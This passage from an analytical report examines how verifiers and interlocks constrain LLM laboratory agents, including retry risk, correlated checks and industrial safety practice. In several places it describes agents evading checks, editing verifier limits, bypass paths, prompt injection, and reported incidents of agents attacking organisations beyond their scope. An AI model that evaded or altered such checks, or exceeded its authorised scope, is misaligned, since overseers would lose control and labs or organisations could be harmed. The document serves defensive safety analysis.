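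On long protocols, the loop made both reasoning models worse. They produced thousands of tokens of reasoning at each state, and the prompt grew to more than 66,000 tokens on average. According to Liu and colleagues, the models then stopped following the formatting rules and failed. Nine protocols are too few to measure the completion rate precisely, but the results are a reason not to assume that a stronger model will improve an existing loop. Deleting old reasoning between states might solve the problem, though the researchers do not report trying it.

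All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have superseded them. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would perform, with or without the loop.

### A later comparison by another group

No independent group appears to have repeated the coding, long-protocol or error-correction tests. The closest work is *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, in which Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared written protocols from their own system, ProtoPilot, with those from BioProAgent and other systems on 294 tasks.

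ProtoPilot scored 94.7 on their grading scale. BioProAgent came second with 91.5, and all the general-purpose models scored below 88.7. Three laboratory scientists also ranked protocols from seven systems for 34 of the requests, without knowing which system had written them. They put BioProAgent first in only 7.8 per cent of the rankings, compared with the 14 per cent or so expected if all seven systems were equally good. ProtoPilot came first in 70.6 per cent, although the figure for individual scientists ranged from 38.2 to 91.2 per cent. Like Liu and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues designed the benchmark on which their own system did best.

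The coding test that evaluated ProtoPilot did not include BioProAgent, so BioProAgent's compliance results still have no outside check. To pass, a whole program needed valid Python, parameters that matched the written procedure, and deck positions, volumes and labware that the equipment's software accepted. Among the newer models tested, Grok 4.3 passed 35.0 per cent of the tasks, GPT-5.5 17.7 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 7.5 per cent. ProtoPilot passed 96.6 per cent.

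These pass rates are far below the 0.995 compliance score for direct prompting in Liu and colleagues' test, but the tasks, models and scoring all differ. One mismatched parameter fails a program here, while a wrong value within the device's limits doesn't lower the compliance score. Jiang and colleagues had designed ProtoPilot to check and revise its code against similar requirements, so its lead doesn't show how well the general models would do with the same error messages.

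ProtoPilot also ran experiments on real equipment. In one, it assembled DNA and inserted it into bacteria, but colonies grew on the control plate, which should have stayed empty. ProtoPilot attributed the failure to inactive antibiotic and too much liquid on the plates. It revised the protocol to change both, and the second attempt gave a clean control plate and separate colonies. The experiment doesn't show which change solved the problem. The repair was also possible only because the step could be repeated.

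## How much risk is left when the verifier makes mistakes?

A compliance score doesn't tell a laboratory how often an accepted command will ruin a sample. That depends on how often the agent proposes something unsafe, how often the verifier misses it, and how often the verifier rejects a safe proposal by mistake. Nobody appears to have published all three rates for a laboratory agent, so the main calculation here uses illustrative ones:

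- 20 per cent of the agent's proposals are unsafe, meaning that running them would cause an irreversible loss.
- The verifier passes 5 per cent of the unsafe proposals.
- It rejects 10 per cent of the safe ones.

Out of 1,000 proposals, 200 are unsafe, and the verifier passes 10 of them. It also passes 720 of the 800 safe ones. The laboratory therefore accepts 730 proposals (73 per cent), of which 10 (1.37 per cent) are unsafe.

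Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the general formula. In simplified notation:

`q = u × m / (u × m + (1 − u) × (1 − r))`

u is the unsafe share of proposals, m is the share of unsafe proposals the verifier misses, r is the share of safe proposals it rejects, and q is the unsafe share of accepted proposals. q depends as much on the agent as on the verifier. If only 1 per cent of proposals were unsafe, the same verifier would give a q of about 0.06 per cent.

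### Two measured verifiers

Two papers from 2026 report error rates for real verifiers, though only on office or computer tasks. Althoubi measured the checker for computer commands, and Dastidar measured the loop for editing spreadsheets.

| | Command checker | Spreadsheet loop |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals before the check | 80% | 10.1% (40 of 397) |
| Faulty proposals missed | 4.2% | 80% (32 of 40) |
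| Correct proposals rejected | 10.0% | none of 357 |
| Faulty share of accepted proposals | about 16% | 8.2% (32 of 389) |

The command checker's error rates are close to the illustrative ones, but about 16 per cent of the commands it accepted were faulty because the benchmark contains four invalid commands for every valid one. If 20 per cent of the commands were invalid, as in the illustrative case, about 1.2 per cent of the accepted commands would be faulty. Althoubi created the invalid commands artificially, and the checker tests whether a command can run, not whether it would do harm.

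A user who noticed only that the spreadsheet loop's warnings were always right would overestimate how much protection it gives.

### What retries add

After a rejection, the agent tries again. If every attempt is independent and has the same error rates, the outcomes are:

| Attempts allowed | Safe command runs | Unsafe command runs | Nothing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 1.00% | 27.0% |
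| 2 | 91.4% | 1.27% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 1.34% | 2.0% |
| unlimited | 98.6% | 1.37% | 0% |

Retries raise the risk from 1.0 to 1.37 per cent because they turn rejections into eventual acceptances. The unsafe share of accepted commands is 1.37 per cent in every row. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same point for chains of reasoning steps. More attempts make the system less likely to give up, but they don't make its accepted results more reliable.

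A small risk per command adds up over a workflow. For 50 such commands, the chance of running at least one unsafe command is:

`1 − (1 − 0.0137)^50 ≈ 0.50`

If only five of the commands could cause an irreversible loss, the chance of a loss would be about 7 per cent, so it helps to design protocols with few irreversible steps. For a 95 per cent chance that all 50 commands are safe, q must be about 0.10 per cent. This could be achieved by reducing either the share of unsafe proposals that the verifier misses from 5 to 0.37 per cent, or the share of the agent's proposals that are unsafe from 20 to 1.8 per cent.

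When a check fails, software can return to an earlier result, but a laboratory can't once it has used up a sample. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The most efficient reliable policy was to check the work after every four steps and return to the last correct result if the check failed. With this policy, only one of 100 chains ended in an error.

The table also covers only retries that happen before anything runs, not commands resent after a lost reply.

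### Difficult tasks get most of the retries

The calculation assumes that every task is equally difficult. That was false even in Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic test, where the model's error rate varied sharply from step to step. Suppose 80 per cent of a laboratory's tasks are easy and 20 per cent are difficult, with the same verifier and the same overall share of unsafe proposals:

| | Easy tasks | Difficult tasks | All tasks |
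|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Accepted at the first attempt | 86% | 22% | 73% |
| Unsafe command runs, one attempt | 0.25% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Unsafe command runs, unlimited retries | 0.29% | 18.2% | 3.9% |

With one attempt, the overall risk is still 1.0 per cent. With unlimited retries it rises to 3.9 per cent instead of 1.37, because most retries are on tasks the agent usually gets wrong. About 12 per cent of the proposals that the verifier accepts on the third attempt are unsafe. Late acceptances should therefore be trusted less than early ones, which is another reason for a low retry limit.

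Earlier research on programming found the same pattern. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write solutions until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a more thorough set. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed only the basic tests. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. If the penalty for a wrong solution was larger than the benefit of a correct one, the best number for a weak model could be zero. In irreversible laboratory work, a wrong result often does more harm than a correct one does good.

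### Feedback changes the next proposal

Retries in a repair loop are also not independent, because each error message shapes the next proposal. Out of 100 first proposals, the illustrative verifier correctly rejects 19 unsafe ones. Suppose the model then repairs all 19 so that they pass, but a fifth of the repairs only avoid the rule that caught them, without fixing the underlying problem. The centrifuge repair that lowered the speed without extending the time is an example.

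The loop then accepts 3.8 unsafe repairs (19 × 0.2), plus the one unsafe proposal that passed on the first attempt. If the eight wrongly rejected safe proposals also pass on the second attempt, all 100 tasks end in an accepted command, and 4.8 per cent of those commands are unsafe. Over 50 commands, the chance of at least one unsafe execution is about 91 per cent.

Good feedback can also lower the risk. In this example, the repair loop is safer than independent retries if fewer than about 2 per cent of the 19 repairs merely evade the check. A laboratory can estimate this share by having an expert examine a sample of repaired programs. The verifier's records can't provide it because they list all these repairs as successes.

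### Running the same check again

Running a deterministic rule engine twice on the same program does not catch more hazards, because it gives the same verdict each time. If it misses 5 per cent of unsafe proposals on the first run, it still misses 5 per cent after the second. The combined miss rate would be 0.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.05) only if the two checks' errors were independent.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) points out that deterministic checks give repeatable results, but not necessarily correct ones. In one run, an agent answering a multi-step question wrongly identified the explorer as James Cook at one step, but the answer passed every check because it was the right type and appeared in a source. In another run, a language-model reviewer noticed a placeholder answer that all seven rules had missed, and the researchers added a three-line rule to catch such answers. A laboratory could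 use reviewers this way while building its rule engine. The pilot had only 47 runs and no confidently wrong final answers, so it can't show how often such rules fail.

A language-model reviewer may give different verdicts on the same program, so repeating the review helps a little. Han (2026) explains in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that the benefit shrinks because the first check removes the errors that are easy to spot, leaving mostly errors that this reviewer tends to miss. In Han's simulated example, half the answers are wrong and each check misses 30 per cent of errors on average. If the checks were independent, 0.24 per cent of the answers that pass five of them would be wrong. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between verdicts, 4.7 per cent are wrong, about 20 times as many.

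The reviewer may miss some errors every time. If it misses 5 per cent of unsafe proposals on one check, and would miss 4 per cent however often it checked, no number of repeats can bring the miss rate below 4 per cent. Repeated checks also reject more safe proposals, and in some of Han's cases they do so quickly enough to increase the unsafe share of the proposals that remain.

### Two different checks with a shared weakness

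Two different verifiers can still fail together. Engineers describe this with the beta factor, which *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) defines as the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Suppose two checks each miss 5 per cent of unsafe proposals, and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause:

- The shared cause defeats both checks for 0.1 × 5, or 0.5 per cent of unsafe proposals.
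- Each check separately misses another 4.5 per cent, and both do so for 0.045 × 0.045, or about 0.2 per cent.
- Together, the checks miss about 0.7 per cent, nearly three times the 0.25 per cent expected from independent checks.

The next table applies this to the full calculation. It assumes that two different checks wrongly reject safe proposals independently of each other, so together they reject 19 per cent of them.

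| Arrangement | Unsafe proposals missed | Unsafe share of accepted commands | Chance of at least one in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 5% | 1.37% | 50% |
| The same rule engine, run twice | 5% | 1.37% | 50% |
| Two checks that share a tenth of their misses | 0.7% | 0.22% | 10% |
| Two independent checks | 0.25% | 0.08% | 4% |

A second check is therefore well worth having even if it is not fully independent. However, improving the parts that the two checks do not share cannot bring the joint miss rate below the shared 0.5 per cent.

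*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a rule engine and several language-model judges on 560 computer actions that they should have blocked. The rule engine alone missed 13.4 per cent and one judge missed 10.5 per cent. Both missed 1.3 per cent of the actions, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent both missed 5.2 per cent of the actions, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected under independence. In the beta-factor calculation, almost half of the two judges' misses would have a shared cause.

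This is good evidence for pairing a rule engine with a language model instead of using two language models. But when tested on actions that nobody had written the rules for, the rule engine missed more than half of them, and its errors overlapped more with the judges' errors. Yang also found that an extra set of rules reduced the rule engine's misses by a fifth but caught none of the actions that three judges had all missed. The tests did not include an agent that adapts to the checks, as a model in a repair loop does.

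Adding more judges has limited value because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them worth about as much as 3.5 independent ones. Using more accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

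In a laboratory, checks may fail together because they share ordinary data or equipment. If a rule engine and a simulator both read a centrifuge's limit from the same registry, one typing error there defeats both. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses protection at the Large Hadron Collider's experiments, lists shared sensors, power supplies, software and maintenance procedures as possible causes of such failures. It recommends protections that rely on different physical measurements. For the overflowing well, a laboratory could combine the software's record of volumes with a balance that weighs the plate, since an error in the record would not affect the balance.

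### How many trials support a low failure rate?

The calculation for the trapped-ion filter's 631 accepted scripts applies to any test without failures. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. A laboratory that has run 50 protocols without an accident can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 30 minutes each |
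|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 30 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,500 hours, or about nine weeks |

If one trial fails, the laboratory needs about 474 trials instead of 300 to support a failure rate below 1 per cent.

Software researchers can tolerate such error rates because they can restore a file after a bad edit. Althoubi tested a tool that edits a file only if it finds a clear match for the text to be changed, and recorded one edit in the wrong place in 8,320 trials. That puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.06 per cent. The true limit is probably higher, because many of the trials were variations on the same 640 edits. The tool also refused many valid edits to keep errors this rare.

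A trial of an irreversible step uses up material even when it succeeds. To show that the enzyme protocol ruins fewer than 0.1 per cent of biopsy extracts, a laboratory would need 3,000 extracts. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the protocol would ruin about 30 of them. Water or dye can replace the extract in most trials, but those trials can't reveal faults that depend on the extract, such as clotting in the tip.

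It is much easier to measure the verifier separately, by submitting unsafe programs with the hardware disconnected. If it rejects all 60 of 60 programs, its miss rate is probably below 5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below the 0.37 per cent needed for the 50-command workflow would take about 810 unsafe programs, all rejected. Han points out that the test errors should come from the agent itself, because a verifier may catch planted errors easily and still miss the ones this agent tends to make. An agent that rarely proposes unsafe programs will take a long time to produce 810 of them.

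The count must also restart when the system changes. In Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches with a different model version from the one requested. Yang discovered this only because the software recorded which version answered each call. A laboratory that uses a hosted model needs to keep the same record, or it may credit its current verifier with trials that an older one passed.

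## What does the loop guarantee, and on which assumptions?

Liu and colleagues did not measure how often BioProAgent's checks miss an unsafe program. They state a conditional guarantee instead:

`P(Unsafe | Interlock, Ω, Φ) ≈ 0`

The probability of an unsafe action is about zero under three assumptions. The interlock, the controller that checks programs against physical limits, must hold back any program that fails the check. The hardware registry, Ω, must cover all the physical constraints. Φ, which matches everyday words to registered devices, must be correct.

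### What follows from the formula

If "unsafe" means breaking a physical constraint, the result is true almost by definition, because a complete registry lists the constraint, the rule engine finds the violation, and the interlock stops the program. Liu and colleagues do not define "unsafe", and they give no derivation or measurement for the "≈ 0".

The guarantee is still useful because, with a gate, the laboratory no longer has to rely on the model's judgement for every command. It relies instead on the registry, the rule engine's code and the matching. People can inspect the registry and the code before a run, but not the matching, because a language model does it anew for each protocol.

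The formula does not give the overall risk. If A means that all the assumptions hold, then:

`P(unsafe) = P(unsafe | A) × P(A) + P(unsafe | not A) × P(not A)`

Even if the first term is zero, the risk could be as high as P(not A). Suppose each of the registry's 22 instruments independently has a 2 per cent chance of a missing or wrong limit. The chance that the whole registry is correct is then 0.98²², or about 64 per cent, which leaves a 36 per cent chance that the guarantee does not apply. The risk from any one program would be much lower, because the program has to use a faulty entry to do harm. The 2 per cent is invented, but a laboratory would need an estimate of this kind to turn the conditional guarantee into a risk.

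Matching a phrase to the wrong device mainly endangers the sample. If the model matches "the small centrifuge" to the large one, the rule engine checks the large centrifuge's limits and the command runs there. The machine is safe, but the spin may be wrong for the tubes. Matching a phrase to the wrong reagent can be worse, because it can combine two chemicals that should never be mixed.

### Why an unlisted hazard does not cause an abort

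Liu and colleagues add that BioProAgent aborts and returns FAILURE when a risk lies outside the registry. This is plausible for an unknown device, because the rule engine rejects a program when it finds no entry for a name, as it did with `new_plate`. It can reject unknown commands and parameters in the same way.

The rule engine can pass an unsafe program when a known device has an unlisted hazard. Suppose the registry allows the centrifuge to run at up to 15,000 g, but nobody has entered a limit for the plastic tubes, which can withstand only 5,000 g. The agent requests 12,000 g. The rule engine multiplies the results for the constraints in the registry, so a missing constraint has the same effect as a result of 1. The program therefore passes, and the tubes crack.

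To abort, the system would need to detect that a constraint is missing. An allow-list partly solves this problem. If the laboratory permits only the combinations of tube, rotor and speed that someone has reviewed, the system blocks a new type of tube just as it blocks an unknown device. However, it also rejects safe combinations that nobody has reviewed. A reviewer can still overlook a hazard, and a tube of an approved type may already have a crack.

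BioProAgent does not always abort when a step needs an unknown device. It can label the step "EXTERNAL" or "MANUAL", which does not count as a failure under its prompt. A step for an unregistered centrifuge may therefore reach a technician as a written instruction. This is sensible, but the guarantee does not cover the step because the registry has no limits for that centrifuge.

### Assumptions the formula leaves out

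The loop's guarantee holds only if the recorded state matches the bench. In BioProAgent's registry, the maximum incubation temperature depends on the plate's material, because polystyrene softens at temperatures that polypropylene can withstand. If the record lists a polypropylene plate but a colleague has loaded a polystyrene one, a step at 95 °C passes the check and the plate warps. A mismatch is a particular danger after a restart. When the flow-chemistry software that Möller and colleagues describe restarts after a mid-campaign crash, it puts the robot in an error state, because the saved record still lists an experiment as running, which can no longer be true.

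Settings left over from an earlier program cause a similar problem. The Duke team's filter for trapped-ion experiments checks each script by the outputs it commands. Suppose a lens can take 100 milliwatts of laser light. One script leaves a channel on at 60 milliwatts, and the next switches on a second channel at 60 milliwatts into the same beam. Each script stays within its own limit, but the lens receives 120 milliwatts. The Duke team leaves the operator to set limits on combined power. Such a limit would help here only if the filter also counted the channel that was already on.

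The guarantee assumes that the hardware does what the software commands. If the relay that powers a heater welds shut, the heater stays on after a valid "off" command. Hardware failures can also make the software's records wrong. *LabGuard* updates its record of containers, substances and volumes once an action passes its monitors. If a blocked pipette tip then delivers nothing, the record may list 40 microlitres that are not in the well, and later checks will use that number. *Safe-SDL* proposes restricting operations when measurements keep diverging from the simulation's predictions, since either the simulation or a sensor must be wrong.

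Someone has to enter the limits correctly, including the units. Liu and colleagues give the centrifuge's limit as 15,000 g in the registry but use "rpm ≤ 15,000" as an example in their description of the compliance score. This is probably just a slip in the paper, but the same slip in a registry could wreck a rotor. The force depends on the radius r in centimetres and on the square of the speed:

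`force in g = 0.00001118 × r × rpm²`

At a radius of 10 cm, 15,000 rpm produces about 25,200 g. If the true limit is 15,000 g and the registry lists it as 15,000 rpm, the rule engine would allow almost the same force it blocked in the published example.

The loop's guarantee assumes that the agent cannot reach the equipment any other way. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues told their agent in its standing prompt that there was "no other path" for it to start a run, but only permissions and network settings can make that true. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* also claims that its filter is the only path, but lists an exception. When the control software scans its folder of experiments, it can run a file the agent has written before the filter has reviewed it. The Duke team left this path open for efficiency and plans to close it.

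The agent must also be unable to change the verifier. An agent that can edit files on the same computer could raise the centrifuge's limit from 15,000 to 30,000 g, and its program would then pass. It could do this without malice, just to clear a validation error. The Duke team reduces this risk by running its filter under a separate user account. Liu and colleagues suggest that a future model could fill in BioProAgent's registry by reading device manuals. This would save work, but a language model would then write the limits meant to constrain an LLM agent. A person should approve every new entry, and the agent's account should not have permission to add entries.

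### Four properties to keep apart

A program can be "safe" in one respect and fail in another:

| Property | Example of a failure | What BioProAgent uses | Does the guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying within limits | 25,000 g on a 15,000 g rotor | rule engine and registry | yes, for limits in the registry |
| Avoiding hazardous combinations | acid added to bleach, with both volumes in range | possibly the language-model reviewer | only if the registry includes rules for chemicals |
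| Scientific validity | a spin too short to separate the sample | the reviewer's "PASS" | no |
| Finishing | repairs that never pass | a maximum number of steps | no |

Limits are the easiest to check because each one concerns a device and a number. Hazardous combinations are harder because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the list of materials. A laboratory with 100 reagents has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the danger can also depend on concentration, temperature and order. The registry examples that Liu and colleagues publish cover devices, plates and volumes, but include no rules about which chemicals may be mixed. If "all physical constraints" includes chemistry, their completeness assumption requires far more than accurate entries for 22 instruments.

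Scientific validity depends on the purpose of the experiment, which a device registry does not contain. BioProAgent checks validity only by having a language model assess it, and that check is not part of the stated guarantee. None of the three tests in Wang and colleagues' robot-arm gate checks whether an experiment can answer the researcher's question.

Finishing can conflict with the other properties. A controller that rejected every program would satisfy BioProAgent's guarantee, because it would never break a limit, but it would do no work. Computer scientists call "nothing bad ever happens" a safety property and "something good eventually happens" a liveness property. Before a run, a liveness failure is mostly an inconvenience, as with the ReAct variant that looped forever without getting its program accepted. After the equipment adds an enzyme to the only sample, stopping halfway may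 itself be a safety failure.

A laboratory also needs a correct test of whether the work has finished. Li, Luo and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot trials, about a quarter of which involved a faulty success test. These tests either contradicted the instruction or required something it had not mentioned. A repair loop with such a test could keep changing a program that was already correct.

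### Why engineers separate protection from control

Chemical plants have long dealt with control systems that can fail dangerously. Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on sensors, controllers, valves and similar equipment working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, and a version for the process industries, IEC 61511.

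According to HSE's *Functional safety*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, engineers normally design everyday control systems for flexibility and production, not to prevent accidents. Failures of these systems often lead to accidents. Plants therefore add a safety instrumented system, in which sensors and logic detect a dangerous condition and operate valves or similar devices to reach a safe state. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) gives five reasons for keeping it separate from the control system:

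- A control fault is less likely to disable the protection as well.
- Engineers can change the control system more freely.
- Assessors can validate the protection more easily.
- Revisions to control functions or data do not affect the protection, which also makes it more secure.
- Engineers need less analysis to show that both systems are sound.

The Association notes that plants change their control systems far more often than their safety systems. An LLM agent may change its control program even more often, writing a new one for every task. If the protection is part of the software that the agent or its developers keep changing, someone has to assess it again after each relevant change. The point about data also applies to the device registry, so a routine update to it should not be able to raise the speed at which a centrifuge cuts out.

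The Association describes degrees of separation that range from "air-gapped", with separate hardware, networks and engineering tools, to "common", in which one controller runs both functions. BioProAgent, as published, is close to common because its rule engine runs inside the same algorithm as the planning model. The Duke filter is more separate, and the oven that supplies atoms to the Duke trap is close to air-gapped because its power supply has no connection to the agent.

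The separation has to include the sensors, wiring and final devices as well as the logic. Suppose the temperature sensor on a heating block comes loose and reads 25 °C. The controller keeps heating, and a software check that uses the same sensor passes. A cut-out with its own sensor on the block would still switch off the heater. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) has a clause on preventing such common-cause failures.

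These standards also limit the reliability that can be claimed. In older guidance on control systems, HSE does not accept a claimed failure rate lower than one per 100,000 hours (about 11 years of continuous operation) for a system that is not designed for safety. Even for the highest grade of protective system in continuous use, the limit is one dangerous failure per billion hours. Under these limits, a laboratory could not claim a failure probability of "about zero" for a rule engine written as ordinary software, however simple its rules. Having an operator watch the system would not justify the claim either, since HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten.

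A university laboratory does not need the full procedures of IEC 61511 for a robot that pipettes water. But separate protection is easy to apply where a fault could hurt someone or destroy an instrument, and many machines already have a suitable device built in. The laboratory then mainly has to make sure that the agent cannot reconfigure that device.

### What a speed cut-out or relief valve adds

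BioProAgent's gate is an interlock. HSE distinguishes interlocks from trips, which detect a hazard that has begun and return the equipment to a safe state. A cut-out that measures the rotor's actual speed and removes power from the motor is a trip. It works whether the excess speed comes from a bad command, a typing error in the registry or a fault in the motor controller.

The cut-out still needs the right limit for the rotor. On some centrifuges, a sensor reads marks on the rotor to determine its maximum speed. If someone fits a different rotor without updating the laboratory's software, the rule engine keeps using the old rotor's limit, but the cut-out uses the correct one.

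A pressure relief valve can be simpler still. In the basic type, a spring holds the valve shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open, releasing gas or liquid. It needs no software, electricity or correct reading from the control system. HSE recommends using different types of technology, such as relief valves, to protect against failures that could disable several electronic systems at once. It also prefers simple solutions to complex ones.

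HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless there is a good reason, whereas interlocks normally reset as soon as the condition clears. This distinction suits a repair loop. A corrected program should be able to pass the gate without human intervention, but an agent should not be able to restart a centrifuge that has just tripped on overspeed, because its next attempts could put the same damaged rotor under load again.

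These devices have narrow purposes. A relief valve protects the vessel but may vent its contents, and it does not stop the reaction that raised the pressure. A speed cut-out leaves the sample only partly separated. Neither can detect the wrong reagent. The devices can also fail, so someone has to test them. Protection that must keep running, such as emergency cooling, depends on power and water, which HSE counts as part of the protective system.

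### Misleading text and the cooperative agent

An agent may propose something unsafe because of what it has read. King notes that language-model agents increasingly serve as the interface to a laboratory's software, documentation and protocols. Some of what they read will be wrong by accident. A manual may describe a rotor that the laboratory has since replaced, or a scanning error may turn 1,500 into 15,000.

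*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) warns that papers, websites and code repositories can contain instructions planted to mislead a research agent, a threat called prompt injection. It cites a test in which GPT-4, running in a ReAct loop, was vulnerable in about a quarter of 1,054 cases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so that rate is a poor estimate for current models.

The Duke team designed its filter for an agent that is not malicious but may reason badly or read misleading text in a log or error message. Such text cannot change which commands the filter blocks, but it can lead the agent to choose a harmful value within the limits. Heating an enzyme to 60 °C instead of 37 °C stays within the heating block's limits but would destroy many enzymes. A language-model reviewer offers less protection if it reads the same text. If a retrieved protocol contains the false claim that no control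 sample is necessary, the claim may end up in the draft and influence the reviewer too.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* recommends separating trusted instructions from retrieved text and comparing outputs with the original instruction. A person should also check any limit taken from a manual against the label on the instrument.

Events in 2026 made it harder to assume that an agent will cooperate. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). According to Anadolu Agency, Claude models also broke into real organisations during misconfigured tests (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

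Those agents were working on cybersecurity tasks, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an agent calibrating an ion trap would try to bypass its filter. But they show that an agent can act outside its authorised scope without an outside attacker directing it. The Duke filter's numerical limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation, but its code screen partly does, because it can miss forbidden operations written in an unusual form.

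The Duke team proposes strengthening the screen with an allow-list of the constructions that ordinary scripts use. This is promising because, in the 631 ordinary calibration scripts, every call named its device and method directly, whereas every evasion that the filter approved used some indirect construction. An allow-list cannot make the screen complete, but the screen would then reject unfamiliar code by default. The team still needs records from long unattended runs to find out how often a normal agent would write such code for innocent reasons.

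### The case for a narrow guarantee

The guarantee covers only device limits and depends on many assumptions, but the Duke team argues that keeping the filter's job narrow makes the guarantee possible to verify and audit. The filter is supposed to ensure that no script drives a device past its limit, provided the operator has declared the device and set the limit. A single counterexample would refute this, so the team could look for one.

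The team submitted 1,932 scripts, including the 631 ordinary ones, and ran about 250 further tests on the filter's internal parts. The filter blocked every violation of a configured limit, including excessive values written in machine units, hidden inside recorded pulse sequences or built up gradually in loops. The tests also revealed gaps in the guarantee. For example, the simulator does not reproduce every function of the device drivers, so its trace can differ from what the hardware does. The team published a list of these gaps and who or what is responsible for covering each one.

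This is a good reply, but it also shows the flaw in BioProAgent's version. Nobody can test whether a registry covers *all* physical constraints, because there is no complete list to compare it with. A laboratory could instead claim only that no program that breaks a constraint in a stated version of the registry reaches the equipment through this controller, and test that by submitting faulty programs. Hazards missing from the registry would still need a person, a separate protective device, or a decision to keep the agent away from that equipment.
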